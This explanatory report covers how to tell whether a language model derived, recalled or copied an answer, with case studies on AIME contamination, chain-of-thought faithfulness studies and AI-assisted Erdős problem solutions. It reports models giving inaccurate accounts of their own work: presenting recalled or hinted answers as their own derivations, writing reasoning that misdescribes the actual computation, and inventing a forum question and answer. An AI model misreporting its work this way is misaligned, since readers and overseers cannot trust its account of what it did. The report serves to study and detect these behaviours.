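# How to tell whether a language model derived an answer or recalled it

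## What it means to recall, copy or derive an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Systems built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in mathematics, science and programming, usually with a worked solution. Often the model reached the answer by the steps it wrote, as the layout suggests, but sometimes it reproduced a solution that was already in its training text or in a file or web page it could open while it worked.

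The difference matters to anyone who relies on the answer. A model that reproduced a solution may fail on the next problem of the same kind, which a model that derived it would probably solve. If the model reproduced a proof, someone may publish it as new when another author had already written it. Test scores also become less reliable when a model's training data contain the test questions or their answers, which researchers call *contamination*. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observed in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that public evidence about AI's mathematical abilities often omits how many attempts a system had, how much humans helped, and how far earlier literature had contaminated the problem.

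### How a passage ends up in the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains to lawyers that the weights determine how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, and do not contain a library of sentences. After "The dog barked at the", for example, a trained model may rate "cat" as more probable than "chair" or "moon". A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then picks a token. If it always picks the most probable one, the same prompt should in principle always give the same output, but if it draws at random according to the probabilities, two runs can differ.

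Models retain some passages in much more detail than a general association such as what dogs bark at. Lemley and Cooper call it memorization when a model gives unusually high probability to a particular sequence from its training data, making the original wording more likely than any alternative. In their most extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta offers for download, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, although the output did name characters that the prompt had not mentioned.

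A model may be unable to reproduce a text that was in its training data. If an attempt to extract the text fails, the weights may still contain it, since another prompt or decoding procedure may succeed. Repetition in the training data makes memorization more likely, so a model is more likely to have memorized a famous competition problem, with its solution on dozens of websites, than an obscure lemma. Beyond that, it is hard to predict which passages a given model has memorized. Published estimates of the memorized share of training sequences range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model, the data and the extraction method.

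Standard training does not record where a model learned something. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) blamed this neglect of attribution for models' unreliable citations and tried to fix it. They built a corpus of invented biographies, attached an identifier to each document, and trained a model to cite the identifiers. The model could then cite, with reasonable success, documents that had not been used to teach it citation. A model with only standard training has no such identifiers. It may still name the author of a famous theorem, because texts that state the theorem also name the author, but the name is another stored fact, not a record of how the model got the proof.

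The steps that a model writes before or with its answer are its *stated reasoning*, also called its chain of thought. The model predicts each step from the text before it, as with any text it writes, so earlier steps can help it reach an answer it would otherwise miss. But the model may have in effect committed to an answer before it writes the first step. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this *post-hoc reasoning*.

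### One problem, three origins

Take a small problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? The answer is 400.

Suppose the question comes from a school worksheet that hundreds of websites reposted with the solution, and many of those pages went into the training data. Given the question, the model assigns "400" a probability close to 1 and outputs it. This is *recall*, in which the model produces an answer or solution that training stored in its weights.

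Now suppose the worksheet was never in the training data, but the user has asked the model to work in a folder that happens to contain a file of answers. The model opens the file, finds 400 and reports it. This is *copying*, which means taking an answer from any material the model can read during the task, such as a file, a web page or the prompt.

A model can also work out the answer without the worksheet or the answers file. A number is divisible by neither 2 nor 5 exactly when its last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9. Every run of ten consecutive numbers contains four of these, and there are a hundred such runs between 1 and 1,000, which makes 400. This is *derivation*, which means producing an answer by steps that would also work on a similar problem the model has never seen. If 1,000 is changed to 1,370, the same steps give 548, while the answer in the worksheet and the answers file would still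 be 400.

The *provenance* of an answer is how the model arrived at it, whether by recall, copying, derivation or some mixture. A reader may be unable to tell from the output alone. If the worksheet printed the argument about last digits, the model can memorize the argument along with the number. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) describes memorized patterns that link an answer to a ready-made chain of reasoning, and warns that a model may reproduce one for a problem that only resembles the original.

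Recall has to cover more than exact wording, because a model that restates a stored solution in new notation is still recalling it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) limits "memorization" to near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, which typically works only when the question's wording changes little, and calls more robust performance "comprehension". That division suits a study of what models can do, but its definition of memorization is too narrow for determining where an answer came from.

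### From reproduction to recombination

Even the derivation of 400 relies on remembering that a number's last digit determines whether it is divisible by 2 or 5. Human mathematicians also work from remembered facts and methods. Most solutions therefore combine recall and derivation, and they differ in how much of the finished work existed beforehand.

Tao calls this "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which introduces a test made of unsolved problems, describes these degrees. At one end, the literature, and hence the training data, already contains the solution, and the model reproduces it. This is what contamination usually means in AI evaluation. Towards the other end, the model uses established results and methods in new ways or new combinations, and such work can count as genuine mathematical research.

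AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős fall at different points along this range. In January 2026, Tao sorted the solutions that had appeared by then. Those that an AI system found entirely on its own were short and mostly used a standard technique. For many of them, someone found an earlier publication that proved a very similar result by a similar method. Other solutions modified an existing one, for instance by completing a partial solution. The more novel work came from people collaborating closely with AI tools, or from mathematicians who used the tools only for secondary tasks such as code and references.

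Tao saw a trade-off there between how much the AI did and how new the result was, but it did not last the year. Adamczewski and Bloom agree that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for three problems that were famous in their fields and had already been the subject of numerous papers. One of these is the unit distance conjecture, which AI disproved in May 2026.

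Erdős problem 728 shows how hard it can be to classify cases in the middle of the range. An AI-generated solution was the first to address the problem explicitly. Tao reported that the mathematician Carl Pomerance then released a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve it. Part of the reason nobody had written this down was that the original wording was flawed and allowed trivial solutions. By this account, the model had no finished solution to reproduce, but a suitable method was available, and we cannot tell from the proof alone whether the model used it.

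Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small tweak to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. "Derived" is therefore a weaker verdict than "original". A model has derived an answer if it recalls a lemma and adapts it to a problem nobody had solved, even if specialists find the result routine, but not if it recalls the whole proof and only renames the variables.

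### Correct, derived, and truthfully described

Disputes about AI solutions tend to mix up whether the answer is correct, whether the model derived it, and whether the claim of derivation is true. A *claim of derivation* is text in which a model presents an answer as the result of its own reasoning, either explicitly or by laying it out as a worked solution.

In the worksheet problem, a model can give the correct answer and still misreport how it got it. This happens if it recalls 400 but presents the last-digit argument as its own working. If it introduces the same argument as the standard solution to a standard exercise, it doesn't claim to have derived the answer. A model that mistakenly accepts 5 as a last digit will count five numbers in every ten and arrive at 500, which is wrong, but its claim to have derived that answer is true.

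Strong evidence that an answer is correct can be useless for determining whether the model derived or recalled it. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A proof that passes is correct, but it would also pass if the model had recalled every line.

A false claim of derivation need not be a lie either. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, and a model may have no basis for a belief about where its answer came from, since ordinary training keeps no record of sources. However, *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that some information about origin can remain available after a model answers. When four fairly small models were asked whether an answer had come from a supplied document or from their own knowledge, their replies depended on a trace left in temporary memory while they were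 producing that answer. The experiments did not test whether a model can name the training text behind an answer or tell a recalled solution from a derived one. On this evidence, a model can more plausibly plead ignorance for failing to disclose recall than for failing to disclose copying from a supplied document.

Convention is another innocent reason a model might present a recalled answer as a derivation. Textbooks, answer keys and forum posts present solutions as steps from premises to result, and a model trained on them writes in that form whether or not it needed the steps. Similarly, a textbook author who prints a standard proof isn't claiming to have discovered it. Tao's essay makes the related point that generative AI in general optimizes for output that looks satisfactory rather than for the property the output should indicate. Instructions can have the same effect. The default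 prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells a model to make sure that its reasoning supports its final answer, and a model can comply by justifying an answer it already has. An innocent cause doesn't make the claim of derivation any truer, and it still misleads readers just as much about what the model can do.

### Faithfulness, and why it is not the same as derivation

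*Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Another prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training* lists two ways reasoning can be unfaithful: including something that played no part in the real reasoning, and leaving out something that was causally important. When a model recalls an answer without disclosing it, its stated reasoning is often unfaithful in the second way. Every step may be sound, but the reasoning omits that the model had the answer before it wrote the steps.

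Other failures have nothing to do with training data. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which experimenters added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps that used invented arithmetic to reach 4. In the terms used above, it copied the answer from the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, acknowledged planted answers only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Failures also occur without a hint. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites work in which models given ordinary prompts wrote logically contradictory justifications because of a bias towards yes or towards no.

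Sometimes a model makes an error in a written step but still reaches the right answer, so part of the computation must have happened outside the written steps. The model may well have derived its answer, but by different steps from the ones it wrote. Unfaithful reasoning alone is therefore weak evidence of recall.

A model may pass a test of faithfulness even when it recites a solution memorized from its training data. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written steps to the answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. A model takes the shortcut when it recalls a number and adds steps that played no part in producing it. But a model that recites a memorized solution line by line may not take the shortcut, because each line can depend on the one before it and the answer on all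 of them. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) also points out that consistent steps alone cannot show whether a model reasoned step by step or explained its answer afterward.

### The checks, by the access they need

How well anyone can answer these questions depends on what they can inspect. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared signals from the outputs, token probabilities and internal states of nine models to see which showed that a supplied document had also been in the training data. The internal states carried almost all of the information, but even they were not enough to prove the source of an individual answer. Much of the useful evidence is outside the model. A literature search or a log of opened files can find the source itself without access to the weights.

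| Access | Check | What would point to recall or copying |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Read the solution step by step | Steps that do not lead to the answer |
| Published literature | Search for an earlier solution | A close match that the model could have seen |
| Task records | Go through the prompt and the files and pages that the model opened | The answer, in material the model read before giving it |
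| Repeated queries | Ask for the source; pose altered and new problems; supply the start of a known text; change the stated reasoning | An admission; the old answer to a changed question; the rest of the text, nearly word for word; an answer that stays the same when its steps change |
| Token probabilities | Measure how probable the known solution is under the model | Unusually high probability on its exact wording |
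| Weights and training data | Search the training data; trace the internal computation | The solution among the training texts; an internal route to the answer that bypasses the steps |

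## Reading the solution for steps that do not lead to the answer

The easiest check needs only the written solution and a reader who can redo the work. The reader recomputes each step from the ones before it, then checks whether the last step produces the answer the model gave. In the worksheet problem, a model that wrongly accepts 5 as a last digit should end up with 500. If it gives the correct 400 instead, that answer probably came from something other than the written steps, possibly recall.

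### An AIME problem about the divisors of 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which covers the model's abilities and safety, includes a real example. The problem comes from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students. It asks for the probability that a randomly selected set of divisors of 2025 is non-empty and has 2025 as its least common multiple. Contestants write the probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and answer with m + n.

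The correct route is short. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 5 × 3 = 15 divisors, and these form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset has 2025 as its least common multiple exactly when it contains at least one divisor with the full factor 3⁴ and at least one with the full factor 5². Twelve divisors lack 3⁴, so 2¹² subsets fail the condition on 3. Ten divisors lack 5², so 2¹⁰ subsets fail the condition on 5. Eight divisors lack both, and subtracting the two groups removes their 2⁸ subsets twice, so we add them back once:

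2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

Dividing 27,904 and 32,768 by 256 gives 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237.

Claude's solution follows the same route as far as 27,904. It attaches 2¹⁰ and 2¹² to the wrong conditions, which doesn't affect the result because it subtracts both. It then mistakenly subtracts 1 more for the empty set. The empty set meets neither condition, so the formula has already excluded it (it counts once in each of the four terms, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0). The model arrives at 27,903/32,768 and correctly notes that this fraction is in lowest terms, but then writes that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237, when the sum is 60,671.

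A reader can add two numbers and see that something is wrong. Finding the slip is still useful because it shows that the model would have got exactly 237 without it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would be right about one time in a thousand.

Anthropic interpreted the jump as "suggesting memorization" and checked the training data. It found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that its filters had missed, partly because of unusual formatting. The exam took place in February 2025 and the model's web data ran to May, so solutions had time to spread. Anthropic reported a score of 92.77% on the exam without tools and warned that contamination may have inflated it.

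### Recall or a silent correction?

The model may instead have corrected its slip without writing the correction down. While producing the final number, it could in principle have restored the count to 27,904, cancelled the factor of 256 and added 109 to 128. The value 60,671 is far outside the range of AIME answers, which may have prompted the correction.

Models can do some reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with no written steps. That length has been growing at about half the rate estimated earlier for software tasks on which models do write out their reasoning. Redwood's researchers acknowledge that their questions include some factual recall, so their estimates mix memory with unwritten reasoning, which are also hard to tell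 apart in the AIME solution.

From the transcript alone, recall looks like the simpler explanation. It requires only an association between the question and 237, whereas to correct itself silently, the model would have had to do several unwritten operations just after writing a different fraction and confirming that it was in lowest terms. The model didn't do the missing work beforehand either, since its thinking before the reply is one line that factorizes 2025.

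The training data strengthen the case, but they mainly show that the model could have memorized the answer. Anthropic described AIME material in general and did not identify a document containing this question. Even if it had, the model could still have derived the answer.

Silent correction and recall are much easier to tell apart when the stored answer is wrong. A correction should turn a wrong result into a right one, whereas recall returns whatever training stored. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes such a case. During training, an error in the answer key had rewarded the model for giving 48 as the area of a triangle whose area is 24. The model repeatedly worked out 24 in its reasoning. Its final response then derived 24 in one line and stated 48 as the answer in the next. A silent correction can't explain that change, but a memorized 48 can, and Anthropic's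 tracing of the model's internal computation also suggested memorization.

This shows that a stored answer can override correct working in a model closely related to the earlier one, though it doesn't prove that recall produced the earlier model's answer of 237. Anthropic saw similar behavior on roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions used to train Opus 4.5. Typically the model confidently reasoned to one answer and then gave another, and Anthropic thought the model had most likely recognized the specific problem. The rate could be much lower on questions from ordinary users, which the model wasn't trained on.

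Outsiders can look for the same sign wherever a published answer key is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI systems, and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically unsound. If a model's steps lead to the right result but its last line gives the key's wrong one, the model very likely recalled the answer, unless the key's error is one the model might easily make by itself.

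### Illogical shortcuts and restoration errors

A single transcript can't tell us how often such gaps occur, or whether they also occur on problems the model has never seen. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, studied both questions, using ordinary prompts with no planted hints. They looked for two kinds of gap in solutions with correct final answers:

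- A *restoration error* is a mistake in one step that the model corrects in a later step, or in the final answer, without acknowledging it.
- An *unfaithful illogical shortcut* is clearly illogical reasoning that makes the problem easier to solve, which the model also never acknowledges.

The AIME solution fits the definition of a restoration error. The term describes only the written solution, so it applies whether the model recalled the answer or silently corrected a mistake.

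Arcuschin and colleagues counted restoration errors by having five models from 2024 solve three sets of public problems in numbered steps, then using another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the steps. It found restoration errors in at most 0.12% of correct solutions to grade-school problems and in 0.2% to 2.1% of correct solutions to the harder sets, depending on the model. Some of the errors were trivial. For example, in a problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y and later used the correct value, 2 × 70 = 140, without comment, which a model could do without having memorized the answer.

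Contamination could explain every restoration error the researchers found. All three sets included questions older than the models' training data, and early trials on newer programming problems found no restoration errors. This is only weak evidence of recall, because the researchers never ran the full count on problems that the models could not have seen.

The researchers did run that control for shortcuts, using problems from the Putnam exam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a shortcut in one solution to a 2015 problem. It needed the sum 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which grows without limit, but it applied the formula for series that settle to a finite value and got −2. It still finished with the correct answer, 17/21.

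The researchers chose 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess and gave them to six models. Three were "thinking" models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking then judged each step of the correct solutions by answering eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the step makes an obviously invalid deduction and whether the model ever admits it. One of the researchers reviewed by hand every solution that met all eight criteria.

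| Model | Thinking | Correct solutions | Solutions with a confirmed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 69 | 13 (18.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 81 | 3 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 172 | 2 (1.2%) |
| Qwen 72B | No | 41 | 10 (24.4%) |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 115 | 1 (0.9%) |

The last two percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper. Arcuschin and colleagues report 8.7% and 2.4%, apparently because they divided each model's count by the other model's total. They also warn that many of Qwen 72B's shortcuts may be incompetent reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer.

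The hand review matters because the judge also flags sound steps. When the researchers ran the same judge on genuine solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it flagged 73 of 2,817 steps, or 2.6%. If these false alarms occurred independently at each step, a sound ten-step solution would have about a 23% chance of receiving at least one. The researchers suspect that the judge mistakes the terse style of Olympiad solutions for shortcuts. Models also over-flag when they judge their own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts, but also in 40 of the other 56.

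### Shortcuts on problems newer than the training data

If shortcuts were a side effect of memorized answers, they should be rare on new problems. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this with 10 of the 12 problems from the December 2024 Putnam exam. All six models had a stated *training cutoff* (the date after which nothing entered their training data) of November 2024 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, produced 91 correct solutions and also served as the judge. It flagged 17 of them as containing shortcuts, and manual review confirmed 14.

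That is 15% of the correct solutions, not far below the same model's 19% on older problems. On this evidence, contamination explains few of the shortcuts. But the control has weaknesses. The authors report five attempts per problem, which for ten problems gives at most 50 solutions, fewer than they count, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. They also acknowledge that a stated cutoff reduces the risk of contamination but does not eliminate it.

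A model can give the right answer without recalling or proving it, as Claude did on one of the new problems. The problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude found that n = 1 works, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then declared after "careful examination of the constraints" that no larger n works. The answer, n = 1 only, is correct, but Claude had in effect guessed it from a pattern.

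Another experiment counts against recall. The researchers took the 13 older problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had used a shortcut and had it solve each one twice more. Of the 26 new attempts, 17 contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those reached the correct answer. Of the 9 attempts without a shortcut, 8 were correct. If the model had firmly memorized these answers, poor reasoning shouldn't have led to so many wrong ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the model's answers to these problems depended on the quality of its reasoning.

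A gap in the steps therefore does not prove recall. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning about a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still ended in the correct answer. In one example, the model used a remembered fact instead of the text. In another, it adjusted its conclusion after partly detecting its error.

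Some gaps are stronger evidence of recall than others. An invalid argument that reaches the right answer is weak evidence, because guesses and lucky errors can also produce one. A solution whose steps arrive at one number but whose last line gives another, like the AIME solution, is harder to explain without recall, especially if nothing in the written steps leads to the second number.

### Newer models, and how well readers find errors

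Such gaps may be getting rarer. A study by Yeadon and colleagues comes close to repeating the test on models from 2026, but with physics problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had correct answers, and 24 of those contained a false step.

In 22 of the 24, the false step did not undermine the answer. The model had corrected the error, made it while exploring, or made it in a side remark, or the error was a calculation slip too small to affect the result. The other two solutions had no valid argument for their correct answers, and the researchers attributed both to luck. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency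 also falls because the mute adds mass.

These figures probably understate how often a model recalls an answer on a typical test, because the researchers had removed questions that required only factual recall. They also knew the correct answers when they finalized the labels, so they could have missed subtle errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

Even experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. In a pilot for the study, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. So if one reader reports that step 6 is wrong, it is worth getting a second opinion before treating that as evidence that the model recalled the answer.

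Models are also uneven at checking solutions. Eight of them judged the solutions without seeing the official answer. On average, they caught only about half of the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but contained a false step, and they wrongly flagged about a third of the clean solutions. The most accurate, Claude Fable 5, caught 73% of all faulty solutions and wrongly flagged 4% of clean ones.

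Giving these judges the official answer made them much better at flagging solutions with wrong answers, because they could compare the two results. It did not help with the 24 solutions that had correct answers, which matter most here. The detection rate on those fell by 8 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the judges that a solution's wrong answer was the correct one. The judges flagged errors in those solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. They now passed 55% of the solutions in which they had previously found the exact faulty step. Nobody ran this experiment on people, but a human reader can guard against the same effect by covering the final answer, working through the steps, and writing down what they lead to before uncovering it.

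### When every step is sound

A flawless solution does not rule out recall. Anthropic found official AIME solutions in its training data, and a model that reproduced one line by line would pass this check.

Stated reasoning can also be mathematically correct and still misdescribe what the model did, so rechecking the steps would not reveal the mismatch. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

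Omissions are just as hard to spot this way, because recomputing the steps can't reveal a factor that is missing from all of them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the model's behavior changes as expected. It found cases in which the stated reasoning omitted important parts of a decision.

The AIME solution nearly passed this check. If Claude had not subtracted the extra 1, it would have written 27,904, reduced the fraction to 109/128 and finished with 237. The answer could still have come from memory, and no reader could have told from the written solution.

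## Searching for an earlier published solution

Even a flawless solution may have been recalled, so the next check is to search for an earlier publication of the same argument. The model could have recalled an argument published before its training cutoff, but it cannot have recalled a finished solution from the literature if none existed. Experts often miss solutions that have been in print for decades, so an unsuccessful search does not rule out recall. Finding an earlier solution proves only that another author published the argument first, not that the model recalled it.

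### Why published solutions go unnoticed

Much of the evidence comes from the Erdős problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In early 2026 the site listed 1,179 of them and classed 41% as solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) explains that an "open" label on the site roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

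The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem listed as open and, as he told Scientific American, "it just told me there was a reference". He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", in a since-deleted post quoted by The Decoder. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems.

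Sawhney's account suggests that the model supplied a reference from the literature and that a person then claimed the model had derived the answer. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, instead blamed the model for repeating answers from the internet as its own.

Weil, Sawhney and Sellke co-wrote a later paper, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which classes these finds as literature search and explains why such solutions are hard to find. Problem 515 concerns integrals of entire functions, a class that includes polynomials and exponentials. The paper that settles it proves a more general result about another class of functions and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Even the published review of that paper doesn't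 mention it, and most of the work behind the comment is in an earlier article in German. Searching by problem number doesn't help either, because the numbers come from Bloom's website, which he launched in 2023.

Newer tools search by meaning instead of wording. Matlas, which Liu (2026) describes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, covers 8.51 million mathematical statements from about 435,000 papers and more than 1,900 textbooks. Bloom, Tao and others have also begun to post language models' failed searches on the Erdős site. Bubeck and colleagues call such a failure a "soft certificate" that the solution is probably not in print.

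### Google's search through 700 open problems

Feng and colleagues tried this on a large scale and counted the failures. From December 2 to 9, 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 Erdős problems that the site then listed as open. The part of the agent that checks proofs written in ordinary language passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined.

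The team could definitely grade 200 of the 212 answers. It judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and often a trivial one. That left 13 answers to the intended questions, which the team sorted into four categories:

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found what appears to be the first correct solution | 652, 1051 |
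| Partial AI solution | Found the first correct answer to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Produced a correct solution that people later found in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found that the literature already contained an explicit solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Only the four solutions in the top two rows count as new, and the team thinks none of them would merit a research paper by itself. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The team rates the solution to Problem 1051 highest. It uses a classical idea but doesn't appear to follow any particular earlier argument.

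At one stage the team counted nine new solutions. That number fell as the team searched the literature, again when outside experts saw the solutions in private, and again after the paper went online, when the mathematician Wouter van Doorn recognized the argument for problem 935. All of these reductions came from finding earlier work rather than mistakes in the proofs. The team calls its classification an upper bound on novelty. It finds it plausible that people had also discovered the four remaining solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, and never thought them worth publishing.

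The longest and most arduous step for the experts, harder than checking the proofs, was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended question. Unlike checking a proof, searching for an earlier one has a natural end only if it succeeds. The earlier result may even be older than the question. Problem 707, which was not part of the Aletheia results, had a counterexample in a paper that Marshall Hall published decades before Erdős posed the problem.

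Similarly, social media briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 333 as the first Erdős solution produced entirely by AI. The Google team quickly corrected this, because Aletheia had already traced the answer to a 1977 paper by Erdős and D. J. Newman, published before Erdős asked the question. Aletheia's answer went through that paper's argument without mentioning Erdős or Newman, and would have read like a derivation if it had not cited the paper in its last line.

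### "Subconscious plagiarism" and what the logs can exclude

Feng and colleagues use the term *subconscious plagiarism* for the danger that an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution. This report calls it undisclosed recall. The word "subconscious" compares the model to a person who has forgotten reading something, but the problem exists whether or not that comparison is accurate, because ordinary training keeps no record of sources.

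The team checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning on the four rediscovered problems for signs that it had taken its solutions from the published ones. For problem 659, the published source was a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, which gave essentially the same result but left part of the problem unaddressed. The team confirmed from the logs that Aletheia had not opened the post. If the logs are complete, Aletheia did not copy from that page during the run.

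Finding no sign of a source in the logs doesn't exclude recall. The team acknowledges that solutions could have leaked into the training data, directly or through another text that repeated them, and that it could not detect this. A model can use what it remembers from a paper without writing down the title, so the title's absence from the logs is weak evidence that the model didn't learn the solution in training. Reading the logs also works best when the reader knows which source to look for. If Aletheia had opened a set of lecture notes containing the same idea, a search for Sheffer's blog would have missed it.

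Sometimes the logs do contain a clue. Problem 1089 is to find how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee at least *n* different distances between them, and in particular whether this number, divided by *d*ⁿ⁻¹, approaches a limit as *d* grows. Aletheia showed that the limit is 1/(*n* − 1)! for *n* ≥ 2. The team's experts found the answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that Erdős had posed the question. Aletheia never accessed that paper in its reasoning, but it repeatedly mentioned the 1983 sequel, whose bibliographic details are nearly the same. Feng and colleagues consider this a "very likely" case of subconscious plagiarism.

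The mathematics makes that verdict less certain. Aletheia cited the sequel for the upper bound on the number of points. It then needed only a lower bound, which it got from a short construction consisting of all strings of *d* + 1 zeros and ones that contain exactly *n* − 1 ones. These points lie in a *d*-dimensional space and have at most *n* − 1 different distances between them. Both bounds, divided by *d*ⁿ⁻¹, approach 1/(*n* − 1)!. A model that could recall the sequel could therefore have derived the rest without recalling the 1981 remark. Aletheia's repeated mentions of the sequel fit both explanations.

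In another case, a different Google model proved a stronger version of problem 75, and the researchers later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper that the model had not cited. They had difficulty telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or plagiarized it. They dropped the question when they learned that the published wording of the problem was wrong.

### The clique-avoiding codes

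Readers can also be misled when they have no list of open problems to check. Bubeck and colleagues include a "cautionary tale" from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a question that had interested them for years.

A clique is a group of two or more of *n* points, together with all the links between them. A parity check is a chosen set of possible links between the *n* points, and a clique fails the check if it contains an odd number of the links in that set. The question is how many checks are needed so that every clique fails at least one. For three points, one check on all three links is enough, because a clique of two points contains one link and the full triangle contains three. For *n* points, a standard argument with randomly chosen checks shows that about *n* are enough.

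GPT-5 found the random argument right away. It then tried to prove that the number of checks could not be much below *n*, but its proofs were wrong. In one reply it made up a question on a Stack Exchange forum, attributed it to one of the two researchers, and made up an answer of *n*. Another faulty attempt contained the useful idea of writing the checks as quadratic equations. When the researchers challenged that attempt, GPT-5 produced a correct and elegant proof that at least *n*/2 (rounded down) checks are necessary.

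The proof uses the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical result about polynomial equations. In outline, it gives each point a variable that is 1 if the point belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. Passing a check then becomes a quadratic equation in which only odd and even matter. The *r* checks give *r* such equations, and one more equation, of degree 1, requires the group to have an even number of points. The theorem implies that the number of solutions is even if the degrees add up to less than the number of variables, which here means 2*r* + 1 < *n*. The empty group is one solution, so there must be another. That group has at least two points, and its clique passes every check. To avoid this, 2*r* + 1 must be at least *n*, which gives the bound.

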